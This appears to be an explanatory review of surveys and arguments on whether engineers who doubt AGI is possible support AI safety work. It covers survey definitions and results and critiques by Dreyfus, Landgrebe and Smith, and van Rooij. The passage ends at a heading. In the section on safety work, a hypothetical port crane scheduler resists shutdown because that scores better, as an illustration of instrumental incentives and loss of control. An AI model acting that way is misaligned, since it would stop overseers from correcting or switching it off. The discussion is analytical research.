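# Whether doubt that AGI is possible changes engineers' support for AI safety work

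## What "AGI is impossible" can mean, and what counts as safety work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Researchers have pursued such AI since the 1950s, and some companies now openly aim to build it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote AGI into its mission in 2018. Safety work, meaning research and practice that aims to reduce the risks of AI, has grown alongside this effort. These risks range from harms that present systems already cause to a possible loss of human control over later ones.

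Some people who study and build AI think that nobody will ever create AGI, or that nobody will do so with present methods. One might expect them to care less about safety work. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from surveys that researchers ran between 2022 and early 2025. Those researchers did not all ask about the same belief or the same kind of safety work, so we need to define the terms before we can interpret the figures.

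### How the definition of AGI shifts

Anyone who writes a survey question about AGI has to choose a threshold. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they worried that existing phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" would lead respondents to link the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

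Later surveys used different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked most of its 2019 respondents about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) set a stricter test, that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that did nearly every job as well as an average employee, but cost more, would pass the 2016 test and fail this one.

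*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". This definition sets a very high bar for scientific research but requires no ability in other work, such as plumbing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) polled more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024 without defining AGI. It notes that the term is highly contested and that the answers therefore depend on what each respondent took it to mean.

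Whether someone seems to doubt that AGI is possible may depend on how the question is worded. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some respondents a question about machines that can do every task and others a question about machines that can do every occupation. The two ideas are nearly the same, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The researchers do not know why. Respondents to the occupations question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have had physical work more in mind. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

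### Five claims that pass for one

"AGI is impossible" is a convenient label for at least five different opinions.

| Claim | What someone who holds it might say | What the same person can still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | "No machine of any design will ever think as broadly as a person." | Narrower AI will do serious damage |
| Out of reach of present methods | "Bigger language models won't get there, though something else might." | AGI will arrive within decades by another route |
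| Too far off to matter | "Perhaps in two hundred years. Nothing I do today will affect it." | AGI is certain to come eventually |
| Incoherent as a concept | "General intelligence isn't one thing, so there is no date to predict." | Machines will beat people at any task one cares to specify |
| Possible but not inevitable | "We could build it, and we could also decide not to." | AGI is close, and dangerous |

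Here, an *AGI doubter* says that AGI will not be built or rejects the claim that it is inevitable. An *AGI believer* says that AGI will be built or is inevitable, whatever the date. A *method doubter* thinks only that current methods will not be enough to build AGI.

The claim that AGI is an incoherent idea fits poorly with the others, because it also undercuts the claim that AGI is impossible. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and early critic of AI, argued in 1976 that intelligence means nothing without a frame of reference. He called arguments both for and against the idea that machines may surpass us in general intelligence "ill-framed and therefore sterile". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists his view among some twenty rival accounts of AGI and related ideas. OpenAI's account is based on outperforming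 humans at "most economically valuable work", and that of the AI researcher François Chollet on learning new skills efficiently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that the shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" and that the field should stop using AGI as its guiding goal. They don't forecast what machines will be able to do. They also concede that a careful definition might avoid some of the confusion, and cite a proposal to grade systems by level of performance and breadth, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. So the claim of incoherence is open to dispute, and a person can accept it and still expect very capable AI.

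Method doubt is easy to mistake for the belief that AGI is impossible. One of Field's respondents wrote that neural techniques, including large language models, could never produce AGI, but this rules out only one family of techniques. Field measured method doubt with the statement "Existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) polled 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. In one item, which O'Donovan and colleagues quote, AAAI asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Neither item measures how many people think AGI is impossible by any route.

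O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents whether AGI is "inevitable". People may disagree because they think AGI cannot exist, because they expect the money to run out first, or because they think AGI is a few years away and want governments to forbid it. People in the last group are probably among the keenest supporters of safety work, yet they count as doubters.

Field's statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a *timeline*, an estimate of when AGI will arrive, with a judgement about what deserves attention now. Someone who expects AGI in eighty years and thinks preparation will take that long should disagree with it. Timelines also change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Progress that brings forecasts forward weakens the claim that AGI is too far off,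 and perhaps the claim that it is out of reach of present methods, but not the claim that the concept is incoherent.

Forecasting surveys also have trouble recording the views of people who firmly doubt that AGI is possible. When a respondent typed "never" instead of a number of years, Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000, so a belief in impossibility became a very long timeline. They also told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point when judging whether it would be good or bad for humanity, so anyone who thinks it never will had to answer based on an assumption they reject.

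### What safety work includes

*Alignment* is the part of safety work that aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. This is difficult because designers have to state a goal in a form a machine can optimise, and they may leave out something they care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and Grace and colleagues put this summary to their respondents. Closely related work on control aims to keep people able to oversee a system, correct it and switch it off.

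The worry about control rests largely on *instrumental incentives* (also called instrumental convergence), which are the reasons almost any goal would give a system to preserve itself or gain resources. Suppose a system schedules the cranes at a port and plans far ahead to move as many containers as it can. It can't move any after it is shut down, so a plan that prevents the shutdown scores better than one that allows it, even though nobody gave the system a goal of survival. The AAAI chapter on ethics and safety, which Russell chaired with Vincent Conitzer, treats such sub-goals as a logical necessity for almost any objective. Many researchers are unpersuaded. If the argument holds for systems more capable than people, the result could be an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future.

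Other safety work does not depend on that premise. Engineers try to make present systems reliable, so that a chatbot does not invent facts and a self-driving car does not run over pedestrians. They also try to make systems secure, so that outsiders cannot steal a model or manipulate its output. Other work addresses social harms, such as disinformation, the loss of privacy, and unfair discrimination by the algorithms that courts use to assess risk. Regulation is a separate category, which covers what the law should require and who should enforce it. Company practice is another, which covers testing a model before release, hiring people to attack it (red-teaming), and monitoring it once customers have it.

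The boundaries between these categories are blurry. The AAAI chapter describes "ethics" and "safety" as imprecise terms that overlap, and gives the example of a recommendation system that gradually leads its users into conspiracy theories, which is both an ethics and a safety problem. Alignment concerns current systems as well as future ones, since developers already use it to shape how chatbots respond, with methods that the chapter's chairs consider extremely brittle.

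Someone who doubts that AGI is possible has an obvious reason to discount work on controlling future systems, but no reason on that account to neglect a biased hiring tool. People who mean quite different things by "safety" will therefore answer yes to a general question about whether they support it.

Grace and colleagues' survey shows how much answers can vary with the question. It defined AI safety research as any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities, and gave examples such as making models easier to interpret, policy research and the study of long-term existential risks. Under that definition, 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted society to give it more priority. Adding the reduction of bias to the examples for some respondents made no measurable difference. When asked about alignment in particular, 54% called it a very important problem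 or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Among the AAAI respondents, 72% backed technical research as a way to tackle AI safety and 61% backed regulation.

The meaning of "support" matters as well as the meaning of "safety work". Wanting society to do more safety work requires nothing of a respondent. Thinking it the best use of a researcher's time is a stronger commitment, and accepting a delay to one's own product to allow more testing is stronger still. An engineer might want far more research on alignment but oppose any new law. A colleague who thinks AGI is a fantasy might want strict rules on facial recognition. Both could truthfully say they support safety work.

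### Who the "engineers" are

The word "engineers" suggests people who write, test and ship AI systems for a living. The samples include few of them, because researchers usually recruit people who have published papers, and most of those who respond work in universities.

| Sample | When | People | Universities and research bodies | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with machine-learning researchers | February–March 2022 | 97 | 71% | 22%, and another 7% in both |
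| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 77% | 23%, including government |
| AAAI | 2024–25 | 475 | 67% (academia only) | 19% (corporate research) |
| Field | published 2025 | 111 | 66% (academia only) | 16% |

Even among industry respondents, few are engineers in the everyday sense. Only three of the 97 people interviewed in 2022 had the job title of software engineer. The industry respondents in the largest survey had all published research papers, which many working engineers never do.

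Industry researchers also seem less willing to answer. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who took their 2023 survey with 589 who had ignored the invitation, and found that those in industry responded at only 61% of the base rate. They found no sign that this distorted their main results by much, but low response also shrinks groups that are already small. In Field's survey, 16% is at most 18 people. They were volunteers, and even in a random sample of 18, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

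University and industry researchers agree on some questions about AI but not others. O'Donovan and colleagues found little difference between the sectors on whether AI companies should need permission to train on other people's work. But researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which is close to the attitude at issue here. The surveys can therefore support claims about published AI researchers, most of them academics, but they are weak evidence about the engineers who build commercial systems because their industry samples are small.

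## How many researchers and members of the public expect AGI

Most AI researchers who have answered a survey on the subject expect AGI, or something close to it, to arrive eventually, but roughly a quarter do not. In 2016, 2022 and 2024, three different samples of researchers answered questions that gave them a clear way to say no, and between 22% and 25% did, although each sample answered a different question. Other surveys, including the best known, asked when AGI would arrive, which reveals much less about how many people doubt that it will come at all.

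### Polls before ChatGPT

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suspected that earlier surveys had drawn too many enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom had approached several groups, and delegates at a conference on AGI were the most likely to reply (64%, against 31% of everyone invited). Those delegates also tended to predict an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Etzioni wrote instead to 193 Fellows of the AAAI, who are senior researchers elected by the association, and 80 of them (41%) replied.

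In a 2016 survey, Oren Etzioni asked respondents when they expected superintelligence. Inverse reported that he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every ...". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% (20 people) answered "never".

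Those 20 people rejected a much stronger claim than that AGI will be built. A Fellow who expected machines to match people at every job one day, but never to far surpass them, would also have answered "never". The share who doubted AGI itself was therefore probably below 25%.

Press coverage added the "never" group to those who had said "more than 25 years" and reported a total of 92.5%. Etzioni took the poll as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. But Stuart Russell, one of the field's most prominent advocates of safety work, had chosen "more than 25 years." He and Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review) that the case for concern does not depend on superintelligence being close.

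Two groups of researchers gave their views in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers, 75% expected AGI eventually and 22% did not. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who publish at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language processing. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. Of the participants, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. These answers show how seriously participants took extreme risks, but not how many expected AGI. Someone could agree with the statement and still think AGI impossible, because a fairly simple system that misread radar data could start a nuclear war.

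### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

The most widely quoted dates come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They reached 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes; 2,778 people (15%) replied. To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. The main forecasts use 1,714 answers to the question about every task (HLMI) and 774 to the question about every occupation, which the team called full automation of labour.

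Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The combined forecast is the date at which the average curve crosses 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

#### Why nearly identical questions gave dates 69 years apart

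The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Random assignment should have made the two groups of respondents similar, and a gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

Something about the questions must therefore have affected the answers. A plausible cause is the series of questions about particular jobs that came before the one on full automation. In the last of these, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. A respondent who had just said that such a job would take a century to automate could hardly say that all jobs would be automated sooner. Respondents to the tasks question were not first asked about such a job.

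The forecasts are also much closer together at the 10% level than at the headline dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The gap widens at higher probabilities because the estimated chance of full automation rises very slowly over time, as it would if a sizeable group of respondents thought it was centuries away.

AI Impacts separately asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median answer implied another 19 years. That is much closer to the direct forecast for HLMI, which was 24 years, than to the 93 years forecast for full automation.

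#### Supplying years and supplying probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. It gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely HLMI was to be feasible by then. Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both halves.

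One plausible reason for the difference is that naming the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely means accepting that there is such a year. A sceptic can type "never", but that takes extra effort. When asked how likely HLMI is within 40 years, the same sceptic can simply enter 3%. However, someone who is sure that HLMI will arrive in 200 years might also enter 3%, so the answer does not separate doubters from people with long timelines.

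Averaging the forecasts also hides doubters. Suppose six out of ten researchers expect HLMI at various dates this century and the other four think it will never happen. The average curve can't rise above 60%, and it reaches 50% only when the six who expect HLMI are, on average, 83% sure that it has arrived. Ten researchers who all expect HLMI, but slightly later, could produce the same combined date. A forecast of 2047 could therefore come from a group with very few doubters or quite a lot of them.

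#### Questions that assume HLMI will exist

Respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist when answering the question about its long-run effect on humanity, so doubters' answers about risk need to be interpreted with similar care. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance.

Suppose a survey asks how likely HLMI is to end in catastrophe, assuming it is built. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, would correctly answer 20%. Their overall estimate of the risk from HLMI is a tenth of that, or 2%. Newspapers that report such answers as researchers' overall estimates will overstate the worries of every doubter in the sample.

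AI Impacts also asked about risk without assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Each respondent received one of three questions on how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A doubter could allow for the chance that HLMI never arrives, so if many respondents had serious doubts, their answers should have been lower than when HLMI was assumed. They were slightly higher, with between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, giving at least a 10% chance. Perhaps few of them doubted that HLMI would arrive, or many thought that less capable systems could be just as dangerous. Respondents may also not have thought through the difference in a 16-minute survey.

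#### Critics of the survey

Soon after the results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher takes for granted, and that almost any answers to them could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He thought the questions about extinction were too vague because they did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do.

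Others objected to the sample and the funding. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply than senior ones. AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, and some researchers thought this might have influenced the framing.

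Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She added that her colleagues held more varied views than people assumed, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction. Her team had also tried to keep opinions from affecting who took part. Grace (2017) explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that the invitations for the 2016 round were deliberately uninformative, so that people would not learn about the extinction questions until they had started the survey.

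The 2023 data support part of Mitchell's suspicion, since people with at least 1,000 citations replied at only 69% of the base rate. This probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor time in the field made a significant difference to forecasts of HLMI. People with a long-standing interest in AGI did not dominate the sample either, as only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive.

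Dietterich's objection is harder to answer. Although the invitation was vague, sceptics could still leave once they saw the questions, and 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered none of them. Nobody knows how many left because they rejected the premise. If half of those 492 did, the survey would have lost a number of doubters equal to nearly a tenth of its final sample.

### What has changed since 2023

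After the AI Impacts survey, the best-known direct measure of doubt is a mid-2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Doubt about current methods was much more common. In the AAAI panel of 2024–25, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI, and only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. All of these people answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

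Predicted dates for AGI have shifted since then, though not steadily in one direction. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for a first general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

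#### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and to members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for 20 April to 11 May 2026.

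The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

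The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 50% chance by the 80% chance of that happening gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and puts the even-odds date in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate questions may come from different respondents. AI Impacts, whose 2023 forecast was 2047, asked when it would be feasible for machines to do every task and told respondents to ignore adoption. The institute asked about a product on the market that most of the panel would recognise as AGI, so its later date doesn't show that experts have grown more cautious.

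People who answered the institute's questions more than once have raised their expectations. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The median expert's remaining 20% could come from a panel in which nearly everyone is a little unsure, so it does not mean that a fifth of experts are doubters. Part of it may also reflect the unusual question, which is about what other panelists will agree on. Someone who expects extremely capable AI but thinks that colleagues will argue about the word "AGI" until 2100 should give a low answer. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. Commenters on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*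 thank the institute for revising an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had presented such a question.

#### Staff at an AI company

We can learn little from these samples about people who build commercial AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

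The 1,334 staff who answered came from every department, so they included lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers. They had also chosen to work for a company that aims to build very powerful AI, and people who think AGI is a fantasy are unlikely to apply. The result shows that doubt about rapid progress is rare inside one leading developer. It can't be extended to the far larger number of engineers who add AI to banking apps or hospital software.

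### What the public expects

Americans outside the industry expect much less. Among the US adults in the Anthropic comparison, 39% thought AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and only 5% of those with jobs thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their work. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, a link that was about equally strong among US workers and Anthropic's staff. Sacher and colleagues did not find a general distrust of the technology.

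The 39% comes from a Morning Consult poll of 10,980 adults from an online panel that people join by choice, according to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean-language summary of the report. About half answered for 2030 and the rest for 2027. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Including them would lower the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Anthropic's staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so the true gap between the groups may be somewhat wider than the published one.

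Public opinion may be shifting quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the question about a month later, in late September, with 7,613 adults, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%. That was the largest change on any item.

Members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys are also more conservative than the experts. One question used a benchmark from the research group METR, which measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public's median was 2037. All three groups expected the record at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours. It passed three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

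Most people outside the 39% have said that AI will not reach one demanding standard within about four years, not that AGI is impossible. A member of the public who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery in 2035 counts as a sceptic in that comparison, but would have counted as a believer in the 2022 interviews.

The table below shows what each group judged. Only the rows for 2016, 2022 and 2024 come close to measuring doubt that AGI will ever exist.

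| Who | When | What they judged | Share doubting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 AAAI Fellows (Etzioni's poll) | 2016 | When superintelligence will arrive | 25% said never |
| 97 machine-learning researchers, interviewed | February–March 2022 | Whether AGI will ever exist | 22% |
| 1,714 AI authors, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | When machines will do every task better and more cheaply | Not reported; even chance by 2047 |
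| 774 AI authors, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | When machines will be able to do every occupation | Not reported; even chance by 2116 |
| 4,260 AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Whether AGI is inevitable | 24% disagreed |
| 475 people, AAAI | 2024–25 | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% thought it unlikely (method doubt) |
| 111 AI experts, Field | Published 2025 | Whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% thought they could (method doubt) |
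| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Not reported; the median expert gave a 20% chance that they will not |
| 1,334 Anthropic staff, Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | Whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 9% did not expect it |
| About half of 10,980 US adults, Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | Whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 61% of those with an opinion did not expect it |

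## Why some engineers think AGI will not be built

In the 2022 interviews, researchers who thought AGI would never exist most often explained that they could not see current progress leading to it. The interviewer had mentioned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, and asked whether there would ever be systems that could do every human job, including a chief executive's or a scientist's.

Engineers have good reasons for this kind of doubt. They see systems fail in ways that demonstrations don't show, and they know that AI researchers have promised too much before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and he expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" (quoted in van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). Forecasts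 like his kept failing for the next six decades.

Still, slow progress is weak evidence that AGI will never be built. The interviewer asked about AGI by any route, including one that needed a new approach, but GPT-3's failings are evidence about only one route, so they support method doubt. That evidence also goes out of date, so an engineer who relies on it should reconsider whenever systems improve. If the argument is right, work on controlling systems more capable than people can wait until the evidence changes, though nobody knows how much warning there would be.

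Philosophers and cognitive scientists have developed arguments that would not become outdated in this way, because they are about what any computer or learning method could do.

### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early argument of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers were then trying to program intelligence as explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus thought this could not work because most human knowledge is skill, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle or how close to stand to a stranger. People learn these skills through their bodies and by growing up among other people, and they can't state them as rules. Any rule a programmer wrote would need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. He argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, so they notice what matters in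 a situation without searching for it. A computer has neither, and would have to sort through every fact it holds to find the relevant ones.

Machine learning has overcome the part of this argument about rules, because a language model can learn to write a tactful letter from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. The part about bodies has held up better. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) apply a similar idea to machine learning. They argue that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and supports the rest of our thinking, and that nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. That last claim seems too strong, since a robot with cameras and touch sensors can record its own attempts at a task.

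If Dreyfus was right, computers will lack a sense of what matters in situations their designers did not foresee. That would be a reason to test them thoroughly and to keep them out of some jobs. This limitation would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a program does not need a body to write malicious code or send a persuasive email.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. They made the case at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and restated it in the 2026 essay. Smith's colleague William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the book's argument in steps, which in shortened form are:

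1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to build a software emulation of the human brain and mind.
2. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and mind will behave.
3. The brain is a complex system, and mathematics cannot provide predictive models of complex systems.
4. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They contrast it with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Scientists can model parts of a complex system, much as a weather forecast does with the weather.

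The argument's main formal claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a player's wealth either grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, and in the long run almost every player loses about 5% a round, so the average over many players is a bad guide to what will happen to any one of them.

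Machine learning depends on averages too. A training algorithm reduces a model's average error on past examples, and that average predicts future error only if the future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations outside that distribution, so even a model that passes every test may not work next year.

#### Replies from physics and from computer science

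People who think AGI is possible often argue that a computer could simulate the brain, because the brain is a physical object and, according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and agree that the brain is physical, but they answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the governing equations and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure. They give a similar answer to people who cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, but not that training would find the right network.

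These answers are reasonable, but they matter only if AGI has to copy a brain, and Rapaport denies that it does. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. An AGI would have to perform somewhere within the range of human ability, by whatever means. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport points out that human drivers lack this reliability, and argues that a better measure is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents.

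Rapaport also objects that the book shows only that known kinds of mathematical model fail. Landgrebe and Smith reply in the 2026 essay that they do not think the human mind can create the kind of mathematics required. They may be right, but this is an opinion about future mathematicians, and their conclusion needs a proof.

A machine with no guarantee of success may still succeed. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they usually cope without any guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. But on their own materialist view, the brain is a physical system that does this. They would have to show why no machine of a different design could do it too.

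#### What follows for safety if they are right

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear* and regard warnings that machines will "switch off" mankind as hyperbole. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they add that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model either mathematically.

The argument from instrumental incentives doesn't require a machine to hate anyone, as the example of the crane scheduler showed, so it isn't refuted by the fact that a machine without a will could not hate. Landgrebe and Smith could better answer that no machine will plan well enough in the open world to achieve its goals when people oppose it. That answer depends on how capable machines become, which is the point in dispute.

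Landgrebe and Smith's account also predicts another kind of failure, in which a system tests well and then breaks when conditions change. They blame AI-written code for high maintenance costs and outages, but say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. An engineer who accepted the whole argument would have good reason to support testing, monitoring and human review.

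### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation. They argue that building a human-like mind is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, and they offer a mathematical proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as needed and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person did in it. The task is to find a program, *A*, that is below a fixed size and behaves in a roughly human way.

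van Rooij and colleagues set the bar for "roughly" very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. The program has to satisfy

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If a person might do two of eight possible things, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The last term is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It can shrink as *n*, the length of the situation's description, increases, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible.

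#### How the proof works

The proof links this task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. That problem is to decide, from examples with yes-or-no labels, whether a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The examples are guaranteed to fit one of these two cases.

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning programs in this sense is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

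Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Anyone could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating them as situations and behaviours, and keep the program that did best on fresh examples. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, there is almost certainly none. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

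This is a contradiction only if no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, even with the help of random numbers. That assumption is slightly stronger than P does not equal NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most complexity theorists believe both, although nobody has proved either.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will behave very differently under careful testing. They are responding to people who call AGI inevitable.

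#### Guerzhoy's objection

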